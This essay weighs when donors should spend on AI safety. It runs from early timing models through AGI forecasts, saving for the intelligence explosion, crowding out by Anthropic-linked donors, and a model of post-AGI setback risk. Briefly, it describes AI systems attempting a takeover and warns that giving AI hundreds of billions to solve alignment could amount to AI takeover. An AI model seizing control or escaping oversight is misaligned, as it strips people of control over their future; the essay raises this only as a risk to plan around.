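Ord (2014) argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* that some kinds of safety work lose value when done early and others gain, whereas the timing argument so far has treated all safety work alike. Early research suffers from what Ord calls nearsightedness. A researcher who spends a decade on one approach may later find that it addressed the wrong part of the problem, or that others would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done at that time had less than a tenth of the expected value it would have later.

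Work that changes the direction of the field or makes it grow is worth more when done early. An hour spent recruiting people, for example, might lead to a hundred hours of later work. The same goes for training and anything else that makes people or organisations permanently more capable. Ord was less sure about a further reason to start early, that some research has to be done one step at a time, so extra money at the end cannot make up for a late start.

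Ord was writing when the median expert forecast for human-level AI was 2040 to 2050. He recommended building the field for about a decade before concentrating on specific research, and that decade has now passed. When the Effective Altruism Forum republished his essay in January 2026, one commenter argued that the field should have put more into growth because it still lacked talent and power. Even if that is right, growth takes years to produce results, so the argument for it weakens as AGI gets closer.

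Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, added a reason to do specific research early. If AI comes late, many other people will have had time to work on its safety. If it comes soon, only the people working now can help, and each of them makes up a larger part of the total. His model assumes that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the total work. One extra unit of work then adds an amount proportional to 1/(total work), and the value of work aimed at early AI, relative to work aimed at late AI, is

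(ratio of probabilities) × (ratio of relevance) × (total work if late ÷ total work if soon).

Cotton-Barratt compared the value of work on AI arriving "soon" (within 20 years) and "late" (in 20 to 70 years), using median estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They thought AI was 0.22 times as likely to arrive soon as late, current work was 1.5 times as relevant if AI arrived soon, and ten times as much total work would be done if AI arrived late. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so by these estimates work on AI arriving soon was about three times as valuable, even though that case was less likely.

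In a second model, he assumed that work attracts more work, so 1% more work today means 1% more at every later time. The comparison then depended on how much work people had already done on each problem, and the ratio fell to 0.66, which favoured work on late AI. He designed the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. The estimates behind the models also varied widely, with those for total work ranging from 1.4 to 30 times as much if AI came late.

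Cotton-Barratt also thought the chance of an unforeseen event ruining long-term preparations was a reason to work early. Like the 2% discount above, this argument assumes that the preparations lose their value when the event happens.

### How timelines and budgets have changed

The forecasts behind these models are now out of date. In October 2022, the median forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, was 2040. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* gives a median of 2033 as of February 2026, with a 25% chance by 2029. The expected wait fell from 18 years to seven, although the median had moved from 2031 to 2033 over the preceding year.

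Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports longer timelines from a survey in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happened, the median expert expected it by 2050, and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) expected it by 2047. After accounting for the 20% chance that it does not happen this century, the date by which the experts gave it a 50% chance falls in the 2050s.

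The shortest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all thought that AI able to replace a company's entire research staff would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They put the chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%. Their main new evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past (range 1.3 to 3 times), mostly because of AI's own contribution.

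Recent experience favours the shorter forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders overestimated it only slightly. The experts in the spring survey expected the best model to complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. One model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

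Shorter timelines mean faster spending in both models. The Metaculus median is now about as far away as 2030 was in 2022, and for that case Cook and Corlouer found spending rates of 25–35% a year. The experts' date in the 2050s is closer to the case in their right-hand column, with rates of 5–15%. Dickens's model gives its top rate of 5% for the Metaculus date, and about 3% for the experts' date as the median approaches. The Metaculus forecast also changes Cotton-Barratt's comparison, because his period for early AI ends in 2035 and the forecast makes AGI at least as likely before then as after. If his other estimates still held, early AI would come out ahead in both his models, by factors of at least 15 and 3.

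Budgets have grown even faster. One contributor to Asterisk estimated the funds of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic-linked donors at $400 billion, 12 times the total that Cook and Corlouer counted in 2022. If 15% of it went to AI safety, the share they assumed, the field would have $60 billion instead of $4 billion. In their model, a richer funder spends a larger share because it can reach the steep part of the S-curve. In Dickens's model, a richer group could probably buy the necessary research with a smaller share. Spending $60 billion at 30% a year would mean spending $18 billion in the first year, and the field probably could not use that much well at short notice.

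For society as a whole, even that would be a modest sum. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, estimated that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk is justified in most cases he considered, and the average across his simulations was above 8%. For the United States, 1% is roughly $290 billion a year. He valued each American life at $10 million, and in his main case he assumed a 1% risk of extinction and gave no weight to future generations. But his model doesn't address when to spend. It has a single period, usually ten years, with the danger at the end, so a dollar does the same good in the first year as in the last.

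A smaller donor has reason to spend early because other people's budgets are growing. With the returns Cook and Corlouer assumed for research, an extra dollar would buy a fifth as much if the field's yearly spending rose tenfold. To make up for that, the donor's investments would have to grow fivefold before the new money arrived, which would take 32 years at 5% a year.

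## The case for saving until AI progress is fastest

In a conversation that Forethought released in July 2026, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson suggested that donors who take advanced AI seriously should expect to multiply their money by perhaps 10 to 100 times. They suggested that large donors hold most of their money until the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI sharply speeds up AI research and, with it, technological progress. An investment that earns 5% a year takes about 47 years to grow tenfold, and Trammell's patient funder may have to wait for generations. This plan could pay off within a few years if AI advances quickly.

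The two men were discussing early-stage research. MacAskill also wrote a draft, which Forethought showed to Manifund and a few others. But in late November, none of the twelve newest papers on Forethought's *Our research* page was about when to give.

### Why wait for the intelligence explosion

The high returns depend on other investors underestimating AI. A share price reflects what buyers expect a company to earn, and MacAskill and Davidson think buyers have not allowed for AI that could do most human work. One reader of Manifund's reply objected that anyone who could easily foresee such profits should start a trading firm to rival Jane Street. But markets can be wrong about AI, and Todd found that almost everyone had underestimated its recent progress.

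The top of the range is harder to believe for companies that are already huge. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when it listed its shares in November 2026 (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). A tenfold rise would take it to $15 trillion, about half of what the United States produces in a year. A hundredfold rise would take it to five times annual US output, which is conceivable only if AI transforms the whole economy.

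Even a donor who earns these returns has to spend the money well in a short time. Organisations grow slowly because they have to find, train and manage new people. The steep diminishing returns in Cook and Corlouer's model show how costly a rush would be. Suppose the whole field has enough money for ten years of steady spending, but saves all of it for a rush at the end. The table shows how much research it would get, compared with spending the original sum evenly over the ten years. (The calculation ignores the gradual ageing of research.)

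| Growth of the saved money | Rush lasts one year | Rush lasts three years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Tenfold | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| Hundredfold | 0.79 | 1.71 |

Without some change in how research gets done, even a tenfold return would leave the field worse off. MacAskill and Davidson expect AI workers to bring that change. Once AI can fully substitute for human staff, a funder is no longer limited by hiring and can add thousands of workers as fast as she can pay for the computing power. She could direct them to work that might otherwise lag, such as biodefence, information security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models). MacAskill and Davidson would also assign them neglected theoretical subjects, including population ethics.

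Cheap intellectual work would also make tasks that consist mostly of thinking cost far less, while land, laboratories and clinical trials might not get cheaper. MacAskill and Davidson expect "crazy philanthropic bargains" for donors who adapt faster than large institutions do. They also think the patent system would stop making sense, presumably because a temporary monopoly is a poor way to reward inventions that cost little to make. They worry that only a small elite will have access to superintelligent medical, financial and strategic advice, so a donor might pay to make it available to everyone else.

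All of this requires money to remain useful after AGI arrives. Cook and Corlouer treated AGI as a deadline, but MacAskill and Davidson do not. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse had already argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. During that time, people would face many hard-to-reverse decisions, on issues such as new weapons of mass destruction and the moral status of digital beings. A donor who still had money could influence those decisions.

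The plan for high returns also depends on money still being useful after AGI arrives. AI shares are likely to rise most as AI becomes able to replace human workers, so much of the profit would come too late to use if AGI were a hard deadline. But MacAskill and Moorhouse also argued that people cannot leave all of these challenges to future AI systems and should start preparing for some now, which is a reason to spend at least part of the money early.

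### What MacAskill and Davidson concede

In remarks that Manifund quotes, MacAskill says donors should still fund the good opportunities that exist today, which he puts at perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. He also thinks the best use of money is often to spend it now on whatever will let a donor give more, and give it faster and better, at the crucial time, rather than on ordinary giving or investing. For instance, a funder might pay to train grantmakers or to test how well AI agents can run a research project.

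He and Davidson think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. One possible reason is that a donor with $100 million could spend all of it on today's opportunities within a year or two, whereas a donor with $50 billion would run out of good projects long before running out of money.

Waiting a long time also risks value drift, the tendency of a person or institution to stop using its money for the original purpose. A donor could guard against this by irrevocably giving her money to an independent foundation whose constitution binds it to her cause. This protects the cause if her values change, but it also stops her from correcting the plan if she later finds a good reason to.

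Spending a great deal at once carries other dangers. Easy money may attract grifters or distort the field, and a much richer world may have fewer problems that a donor can solve cheaply. According to Forethought, MacAskill himself worries that the whole argument might fail if donors can learn to give well on a large scale only through successive real-world trials. AI workers could not shorten a three-year trial, though they could analyse its results in an afternoon.

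### When other donors hold the same shares

A week after the episode came out, Manifund published a reply calling for much faster giving. MacAskill's draft proposes spending 5% of today's budget by the end of 2029, while Manifund prefers 30–50%. If spread evenly, that is about 1.5% of today's budget a year for MacAskill and about 9–15% for Manifund. Cook and Corlouer's rates for 2022–2030 ran from 5% to 35%, so Manifund's proposal is within their range and MacAskill's is well below it.

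Manifund's main argument is that waiting to give can reduce a donor's share of total funding. In its deliberately simple example, which assumes far less charitable giving than there really is, a donor can give $1 billion this year and provide half of all philanthropic funding. She could instead invest the $1 billion until it becomes $10 billion. But future donors who expect an intelligence explosion already own AI shares. They could give $100 billion a year at today's prices, and their money would also grow tenfold, to $1 trillion a year. Her $10 billion would then be 1% of the total.

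The tenfold return does not change her share, because it multiplies everybody's money equally. Her share falls from 50% to 1% because the other donors, who give very little today, have started giving by then. To gain on them, she would need a higher return than theirs, which she cannot get by buying the stocks they already own.

A short formula shows what would have to be true for waiting to pay. Suppose that at any given time, each 1% increase in a cause's funding does the same amount of good (η = 1). A dollar that a donor saves then does

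pVR/G

times as much good as a dollar she spends now. Here R is the growth of her own money and G is the growth of total funding for the cause. V is how much a 1% increase in funding is worth during the intelligence explosion, compared with today, and p is the chance that money can still affect the outcome by then. In Manifund's example, R is 10 and G is about 500, so waiting pays only if pV is more than about 50. MacAskill and Davidson could reply that AI workers, bargains and momentous decisions make V very large. But it would have to be enormous to justify waiting in this case.

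The result is less extreme if returns to extra money diminish more slowly. With V and p both equal to 1 and η = 0.5, the later $10 billion would do 38% as much good as $1 billion today. The later money would do more good only if η is below about 0.35, but Cook and Corlouer assumed 0.7 for safety research.

A donor to AI safety should count only the money that reaches her own field. *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025), by the head of Manifund, puts safety spending in the hundreds of millions of dollars a year and nonprofit spending on climate change at about $10 billion. Suppose other funders' spending on AI safety rises from $500 million a year now to $10 billion a year by the time of the intelligence explosion. A donor who gives $100 million today provides 17% of the field's funding for the year. If she waits and her money grows tenfold, she provides 9%, so waiting is better if pV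 is more than about 1.8, a much easier condition to meet than pV > 50. If she instead earns 5% a year for five years, her $128 million is little more than 1% of the total.

Crowding out therefore hurts a donor most if she saves in ordinary investments, and less if she holds AI shares and works in a field that new donors are slow to enter.

Manifund had other reasons for giving sooner. New organisations need time to work out what to do and to earn trust, and donors need time to see which grants succeed. This is close to MacAskill's own worry about real-world learning, and Manifund thinks ordinary giving already accomplishes much of the preparation he favours. It also disputed that there is so little to fund today, pointing out that $20 billion would go into the 2026 American election. Its suggestions included a $100 million gift to its own regranting programme. Manifund runs a funding platform,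 so it stands to gain from faster giving, but this doesn't affect the arithmetic.

### When the outcome is already decided

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, called MacAskill's position "bonkers" in a passage that a reader posted under the forum copy of Manifund's reply. Mowshowitz expects money to have lost most of its use by the time the investments pay off. If AI development has gone badly by then, he argues, the donor will be dead or humanity will have already lost control. If it is going well, funding will be abundant and the best chances to make a difference will have passed. On his view, p in the formula above is small, and V is small even when the outcome is still open.

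This leaves out the possibility that matters most to MacAskill, an intelligence explosion that lasts several years, in which people survive the beginning but have yet to settle what follows. Carol N, who posted the reply on the forum, thought this explained much of the disagreement. MacAskill believes that some futures in which humanity survives are enormously better than others, so steering towards the best could be worth more than preventing extinction. Many of the choices that determine which future we get may come late. A donor who wants to keep AI from killing everyone has fewer chances to act late, so Mowshowitz's objection applies much more strongly to her.

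She has a further problem with AI workers. MacAskill has suggested that a donor might eventually let an aligned AI, one that reliably does what its developers intend, run her foundation. But safety research is supposed to produce the very AI that people could trust with such work. Manifund objected that waiting for better AI and then giving it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds like letting AI take over. AI workers might still help if people have ways to check their work, but somebody has to pay to develop those methods beforehand.

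Mowshowitz also objects that investing in AI may speed up the technology that worries the donor. This depends partly on how the donor invests. When Anthropic listed its shares, buyers paid the company $81.3 billion for new shares, and it can spend that money on developing AI. A donor who buys shares from another investor gives the company nothing directly, although strong demand for its shares makes it cheaper for the company to raise money later.

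### How much donors hold, and when they can sell

Anthropic's listing has made the wave of new money in Manifund's example much easier to measure. The table uses figures Canelakes reported, all converted to the offer price of $83 a share.

| Source of money | Value at $83 a share | When it could reach charities |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | No timetable yet |
| Employees' pledges and the company's matching gifts | $66 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
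| The seven co-founders' pledges | $112 billion | Partly from spring 2027, the rest by late 2027 |

These come to about $248 billion, and the total moves with the share price. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $87.64 two trading days later, a fall of 21%.

Most holders have to wait up to 180 days to sell, and the co-founders up to 365, although large parts of both periods could end early after the company reports its results. The co-founders' money is also the least certain. They have pledged 80% of their shares, but Anthropic told regulators that these pledges are "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so only the co-founders' own resolve protects the pledges from value drift.

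A donor can give up that freedom. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, and his wife Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit last year (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). This commits the money to charity but does not by itself set a date for spending it.

The terms of the Public Benefit Fund strengthen Manifund's argument. Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company to the fund for every 50% rise in value above a baseline, which would put the next addition at about $124.50 a share. At that price, a donor who bought at $83 would have gained 50%, while the fund would have grown from 5% to 7% of the company and slightly more than doubled in value. If AI shares rise far enough, charitable money can therefore grow faster than a donor's investment in the same shares.

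OpenAI's donors may be further from turning their wealth into grants. In August, before Anthropic's listing, Manifund described donors' wealth in both companies as illiquid, or hard to sell. The $400 billion estimate from Asterisk's contributor includes the OpenAI Foundation, whose main asset is its stake in OpenAI. An owner that large also has to sell slowly, since a large sale would push the price down.

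Pledged money does not always become grants, which weakens the crowding-out argument. Pollard cites a May estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the leading American AI companies' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. That is well under half the $100 billion in Manifund's example, but it would still cut the donor's share from 50% to less than 3%. The historian Benjamin Soskis told Pollard that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe". Employees can also leave shares for years in donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts with no yearly payout requirement. Much of what they give will go to global health, animal welfare and other causes.

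Moskovitz and Tuna's funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), plans to spend faster in response to the expected increase in donations, which fits Manifund's reasoning. Until the sales restrictions end in 2027, a donor with cash faces less competition to fund good projects than she probably will afterwards, and the groups she supports now have time to grow before the larger sums arrive.

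### AI shares in a catastrophe

One advantage of AI shares for a donor who worries about AI is that they should rise most if AI advances quickly, which is when MacAskill would want her to spend. If progress stalls, she will probably have less money but more time to use it.

This match fails in a catastrophe. A war over Taiwan, where one company makes most of the world's most advanced chips, could severely damage both AI development and the value of AI companies. A serious AI accident could lead governments to halt development, making the shares collapse while safety research is needed as much as ever. The field lost funding in a similar way when FTX collapsed in 2022.

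Diversifying is a fairly cheap way to protect a fund against a collapse limited to AI shares. Suppose a donor holds 80% of her fund in AI shares and 20% in assets that keep their value. If AI shares rise tenfold, she ends up with 8.2 times her original money instead of 10 times. If they become worthless, she still has a fifth of her original money.

It protects her much less in a catastrophic setback, which would probably wipe out her other investments too. The danger may be greatest while she waits. One reader of Manifund's reply argued that the risks of nuclear war and pandemics rise sharply as AGI approaches, so work on surviving them, such as growing crops in simulated nuclear winter, has to come well before AGI.

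This danger barely lowers the expected return. A 5% chance that a catastrophe destroys the fund before she spends it reduces a tenfold expected return to 9.5-fold. But all of that return comes from futures without a catastrophe. If MacAskill is right that donors should also save in case a setback forces humanity to develop advanced AI again, they will need something that survives it, and AI shares almost certainly would not.

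## The case that setbacks are a reason to save

In his book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill argued that even if a catastrophe killed 99.9% of people, the 8 million survivors and their descendants would very probably regain today's technology eventually. He puts the chance at well over 95%. People who care most about the long-run future usually conclude that such a catastrophe, though terrible for everyone alive at the time, matters far less than extinction.

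MacAskill has since described a danger that this conclusion leaves out. If a catastrophe destroys advanced AI that people had built safely, their descendants will have to build it safely again. He named the extra risk after Sisyphus, the king in Greek myth who had to keep rolling the same boulder up a hill, though he doesn't expect humanity to have to keep rebuilding AI forever. He presented the idea in a draft that he wrote in about a day, with heavy use of AI, and posted online for comment. Most of its numbers are illustrations rather than forecasts.

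A setback before AGI would postpone humanity's first attempt rather than add another. MacAskill originally described the first attempt as lasting until the world had both reasonably good global governance and aligned superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). A commenter pointed out that few catastrophes would still threaten a world that secure. MacAskill agreed that the attempt should end earlier, once people know how to align even superintelligence. He is concerned about setbacks that come after that point but before the world is governed well enough to prevent them.

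### Four routes to a setback after AGI

An engineered pandemic is one of the likelier causes of a setback. AI could let many people design pathogens long before society has protected itself against them. MacAskill thinks even the worst pandemic would probably leave survivors, because a pathogen cannot easily reach remote islanders, submarine crews or researchers in Antarctica, and a few people may have genetic resistance. One commenter doubted that a disease could set civilisation back once robots were as capable as people. Robots don't fall ill or depend on farming, and a few AI systems could preserve expertise in almost every field. If that is right, pandemics are mainly a danger in the years before such robots become common.

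Robots would be less help in a nuclear war, which could destroy the power stations and factories they need. MacAskill worries that an AI-driven arms race might greatly enlarge the world's nuclear arsenals. A war could then kill more than 90% of people through explosions and the famines of a nuclear winter, although New Zealand and parts of South America would probably suffer less.

A failed takeover attempt by AI could also cause a setback. People and aligned AI might stop a group of powerful AI systems from seizing control, but the fight could lead to a nuclear exchange or destroy most of the electrical grid.

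MacAskill's last route is slower and, he admits, more speculative. After some frightening close calls, a religious or ideological movement wins a complete ban on advanced AI. Birth rates keep falling, and over the centuries industries close and technical knowledge is lost. By 2400 the world might have a few hundred million people who can no longer make advanced computer chips. When the population recovers, it has to develop AGI again. A commenter objected that groups with high birth rates would tend to replace those that stopped having children, which would make such a long decline less likely.

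All four routes depend on aligned superintelligence not simply preventing the disaster. MacAskill thinks several rival powers may control such systems, and he expects them to still coordinate badly. AI might improve disease surveillance but also make biological weapons cheaper and wars quicker to escalate. An AI that every country trusted to overrule its government could remove much of the danger, but he thinks the first few decades after AGI could pass without one. One commenter said that MacAskill stated this view clearly but didn't make much of a case for it. Another said the opposite assumption had often frustrated them over the past 20 years, but they could not remember any good writing about it.

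### How much risk a second attempt adds

Let p be the chance that an attempt at advanced AI ends in existential catastrophe, and let q be the chance of a setback if it doesn't. In the simplest version of MacAskill's model there can be only one setback, and the second attempt is as dangerous as the first, which may well be wrong. Humanity can fail at the first attempt, with probability p. It can also succeed (1 − p), suffer a setback (q) and fail at the second attempt (p). Adding the two gives

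total risk = p + (1 − p)qp.

If p and q are both 10%, the second term is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1, so the possibility of a setback adds 0.9 percentage points and brings the total risk to 10.9%. When p is small, the possibility of a setback multiplies the original risk by about 1 + q.

A setback adds more risk when the first-run risk is higher. 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* reports that Ord estimated in *The Precipice* a 1 in 6 chance that humanity destroys its future this century. With q still at 10%, a setback adds about 1.4 points to that risk, raising the total from 16.7% to 18.1%. Ord attributed about 10 points of his estimate to AI and most of the rest to other causes, so this calculation assumes that a recovering civilisation would face all of these dangers again.

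The effect on particular dangers can be much greater. Ord put the existential risk from nuclear war at about 0.1%, since it would be very unlikely to kill everyone. Suppose there is also a 5% chance of a nuclear war after AGI that causes a setback, and the second attempt carries a 10% risk. That adds 0.5 percentage points, making the total risk from nuclear war six times the direct risk. At the same 10% risk for the second attempt, a 10% chance of a setback from a pandemic would add 1 percentage point to Ord's 3.3% for engineered pandemics.

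Nothing guarantees that a second attempt would be the last. To allow for repeated setbacks, let E be the chance that humanity eventually suffers an existential catastrophe. After a setback, it is back where it started and faces the same E, so

E = p + (1 − p)qE,

and solving for E gives

E = p / (1 − (1 − p)q).

By the same reasoning, the average number of attempts is 1/(1 − (1 − p)q). Here are the results if each attempt carries a 10% risk.

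| Chance of a setback after each success (q) | Total risk, one setback at most | Total risk, repeated setbacks | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.9% | 11.0% | 1.1 |
| 25% | 12.3% | 12.9% | 1.3 |
| 50% | 14.5% | 18.2% | 1.8 |
| 90% | 18.1% | 52.6% | 5.3 |

The possibility of repeated setbacks hardly matters when setbacks are rare, but becomes the most important factor when they are likely. If every success were followed by another setback, humanity would keep trying until it failed.

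One commenter thought that several attempts would weaken the case for concentrating so heavily on existential risk in any single period. The model supports this only if q is large. The first attempt accounts for 91% of all the risk when q is 10%, and 55% when q is 50%.

The value of q also depends on how large a setback has to be to count. Some commenters thought that MacAskill's threshold of 100 years might be too high, because losing even ten years could force people to repeat much of the dangerous period, and smaller catastrophes are more likely. One proposed counting any catastrophe that destroys all aligned superintelligence, however much progress is lost. This definition fits the model better, because a civilisation that had lived with aligned AI for 200 years could fall back by 100 and still have it. Counting smaller setbacks would raise q, but a civilisation that lost only ten years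 would probably remember far more about how to align AI, so its second attempt would be less dangerous.

### What saved money would be for

The usual argument for spending early assumes that AI safety will be largely solved if humanity gets through the arrival of AGI, leaving little use for any remaining money. MacAskill replies that if a setback could still happen, preventing it will remain important work. He concludes that donors concerned with the long-term future could reasonably put a larger share of their money into endowments and other institutions that would stay influential after AGI. He calls this a modest push towards patient philanthropy.

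In this argument, the donor spends her money after AGI has gone well and before any setback. She might pay for defences against pandemics, for example, or for diplomacy between nuclear powers. Her fund doesn't need to be able to survive a collapse, as long as she spends it in time to prevent one. It would need to survive if it were meant to help the survivors make a second attempt.

But a donor can work on setbacks now. Better pandemic defences built today could still protect people after AGI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives examples of work that is feasible only before AGI, such as agreements to share power after AGI and reforms to slow-moving institutions. Either could lower q. MacAskill's reason for giving more weight to nuclear war and pandemics is therefore partly a reason to spend on them now. Only work that will be better or cheaper after AGI is a reason to save.

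Governance may be the hardest part of AI safety to postpone. MacAskill argues that if one broadly trusted coalition controlled the leading AI, fewer powers would be able to start a catastrophic war, although he also fears what a malevolent or incompetent coalition might do. One commenter warned that trying to create such a world could itself cause a setback, because nuclear-armed governments might attack rather than let a rival take control of the future, even if they expected its AI to be benevolent. A fund that waited until after AGI would be too late to help prevent such an attack.

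### How much the money would have to grow

MacAskill used his repeated model to compare the value of reducing p and q. Write D for 1 − (1 − p)q, the bottom of the formula for E. A small cut in p lowers E by (1 − q)/D² times the size of the cut, and a small cut in q lowers it by p(1 − p)/D² times the size. Dividing one by the other shows that a one-point cut in p is worth

(1 − q) / (p(1 − p))

times as much as a one-point cut in q.

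At p = q = 10%, this ratio is 10. Lowering p by one point reduces the eventual risk by about 1.1 points, while lowering q by one point reduces it by about 0.11. Preventing a setback makes a difference only if the first attempt would have succeeded and a later one would have failed. With a 10% risk each time, the chance of a success followed by a failure is only 9%.

MacAskill did not use the ratio to decide when to give, but it provides a simple test for that decision. A donor could spend money now to reduce p, or invest it and spend it after AGI to reduce q. If reducing either risk by one percentage point costs the same, and the reduction is proportional to the spending, her investment has to grow tenfold to do as much good as spending now, which takes about 47 years at 5% a year.

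This break-even falls as p rises to 50%, because a second attempt becomes more likely to fail. It is 4.8 times at p = 25% and 3.6 times at p = 50%. Above 50% it rises again, because humanity becomes less likely to get through the first attempt, and at p = 90% it is back to ten times.

The result changes if money removes a fraction of a risk instead of a fixed number of percentage points. The ratio then becomes (1 − q)/((1 − p)q). One commenter suggested that this assumption might be more natural for alignment research, where doubling resources could reduce whatever risk exists by a certain proportion. The table compares the two assumptions, with q held at 10%.

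| Risk per attempt (p) | Growth needed if a dollar removes equal points | Time to reach it at 5% | Growth needed if a dollar removes equal fractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 times | 47 years | 10 times |
| 25% | 4.8 times | 32 years | 12 times |
| 50% | 3.6 times | 26 years | 18 times |

Pessimism about AI does not clearly favour saving. Under the second assumption, a donor who thinks AI is very dangerous has more reason to spend now, because cutting a 50% risk by a tenth is worth far more than cutting a 10% risk by a tenth.

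The break-even also depends on q. If q is 50% and p is 10%, it falls from 10 times to 5.6 times if a dollar removes the same number of percentage points from each risk, and to 1.1 times if it removes the same fraction of each. A donor who believes that a setback is as likely as not, and that a dollar removes the same fraction of each risk, could justify saving with almost no investment return.

The costs of reducing the two risks can also differ. If removing a point of setback risk costs a fifth as much as removing a point of AI risk, doubling the money is enough at p = q = 10%. MacAskill's model doesn't include these costs, and his draft doesn't estimate them.

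His formula assumes that a cut in p or q lasts through every later attempt, but most of what a donor funds will probably help only once. A one-time benefit makes both cuts slightly less valuable but leaves the ratio of their values unchanged. If safety research would survive a setback and help again, but work to prevent setbacks would not, the break-even rises from 10 to 11.

### Whether the money would arrive in time

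Ordinary investments may grow too slowly. A fund that begins now and earns 5% a year will take until about 2073 to grow tenfold, and by then the world may be much safer. If AGI arrives in 2033, the current Metaculus median, and the danger of a setback is spread evenly over the 50 years after that, only a fifth of the danger will be left to prevent in 2073.

Nobody knows how long the danger would last. Carl Shulman, who studies existential risk, thinks it quite likely that the yearly risk of existential catastrophe will approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives, partly because aligned AI could block threats from other AI. One of MacAskill's commenters expected the risk of a general collapse to fall dramatically once people had space settlements that no single disaster could reach. Others thought such settlements would be slow to arrive. MacAskill estimated that civilisation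 could double its energy use about 40 times before it needed to leave the solar system, and those doublings might take decades even if industry grew explosively.

AI shares could reach the tenfold break-even, perhaps within a few years. MacAskill and Davidson discussed gains of 10 to 100 times on Forethought's podcast. A donor who expects such gains could therefore pass the test at p = q = 10%, if a dollar still buys as much risk reduction after AGI as it does now.

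Another comment on the draft is that the world will be more valuable to protect if it survives the arrival of superintelligence, but this does not strengthen the case for saving. If the arrival carries a 10% existential risk, a world that has survived it is worth about 11% more than today's world, because it no longer faces that risk. A donor deciding today, however, has only a 90% chance of reaching that world, so the two effects cancel. The calculation of E already includes both.

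The comment does point to a better use for saved money than preventing setbacks, which is preventing extinction after AGI. Extinction would destroy the whole future, whereas a setback destroys it only if a later attempt goes wrong. If an engineered pandemic could still kill everyone after AGI, a one-point cut in that risk would be worth about nine-tenths as much as a one-point cut in p today. Saved money would then need to grow to only about 1.1 times its original amount to match spending today. There may be less of this risk to remove, however, since MacAskill thinks a pandemic is much more likely to cause collapse than extinction.

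### If aligned AI makes the world rich

Saved money may also matter less in a world with aligned AI. One commenter on MacAskill's draft argued that such AI would probably create enormous resources, so donors would still do better to spend early even if existential risk declined slowly. People then could pay for their own pandemic defences with wealth far greater than today's endowments.

This is the crowding-out problem from Manifund's example on a larger scale. Suppose that each 1% increase in funding does the same amount of good (η = 1), and that with equal funding, an extra dollar would remove as many points of setback risk as of AI risk. Funding for AI safety is now $500 million a year. If the world after AGI spends $50 billion a year on preventing setbacks, a hundred times as much, an extra dollar there does a hundredth as much good. At p = q = 10%, the donor's investment then has to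 grow a thousandfold to break even, instead of tenfold. Even if returns diminish more slowly (η = 0.5), it has to grow a hundredfold, which is the top of MacAskill and Davidson's range.

But a rich world might not spend its money this way. Preventing a global catastrophe benefits everyone, so each country has a reason to leave the cost to others. Jones's estimates would justify the United States alone spending hundreds of times more on AI risk than donors give to the whole field of AI safety. Rival governments with superintelligence might put their new wealth into weapons, and people who had just survived the arrival of AGI might believe the danger was over. If only $50 million a year went to preventing setbacks, an extra dollar would do ten times as much good as in a field with $500 million, and saved money would break even without growing.

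The abundance objection therefore depends on how much of the new wealth goes to prevention. It is strongest if governments have superintelligent advisers and listen to them, and weakest in the badly coordinated world MacAskill describes, which is also where setbacks are most likely. That gives a donor some reason to keep a reserve for such a world, though not to save most of her money for it. Even Mowshowitz, who rejected saving for the intelligence explosion, allowed in the passage posted under Manifund's reply that donors could hedge across different possible futures.

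MacAskill could also answer that a setback might wipe out the new wealth and leave a poor civilisation that badly needed help. But the commenter who raised the objection anticipated this reply and pointed out that a collapse large enough to destroy the wealth created by AGI would probably destroy the donor's savings too.

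## Does a setback destroy the savings and the safety work alike?

A setback might destroy the safety work a donor buys instead of saving, so it is not enough to object to saving, as one commenter does, on the grounds that a collapse would probably destroy the money. It also matters whether she loses all her money or only part of it. Neither MacAskill's draft nor the comments on it work through these cases. The calculations below adapt standard economic models of saving to a donor, using illustrative numbers.

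### If the donor loses everything

Suppose a setback leaves the donor with no money and no other way to affect what happens next. Ramsey's rule gives the best yearly spending share for a cause's only funder. To apply it here, she adds the yearly chance of a setback to her discount rate. With a 5% return, a 3% discount rate and a 1% yearly chance of a setback, she should use a discount rate of 4%. At η = 1, that raises the share of the fund she spends each year from 3% to 4%. The share also rises at other values of η, because any money she still holds when the setback comes does no good.

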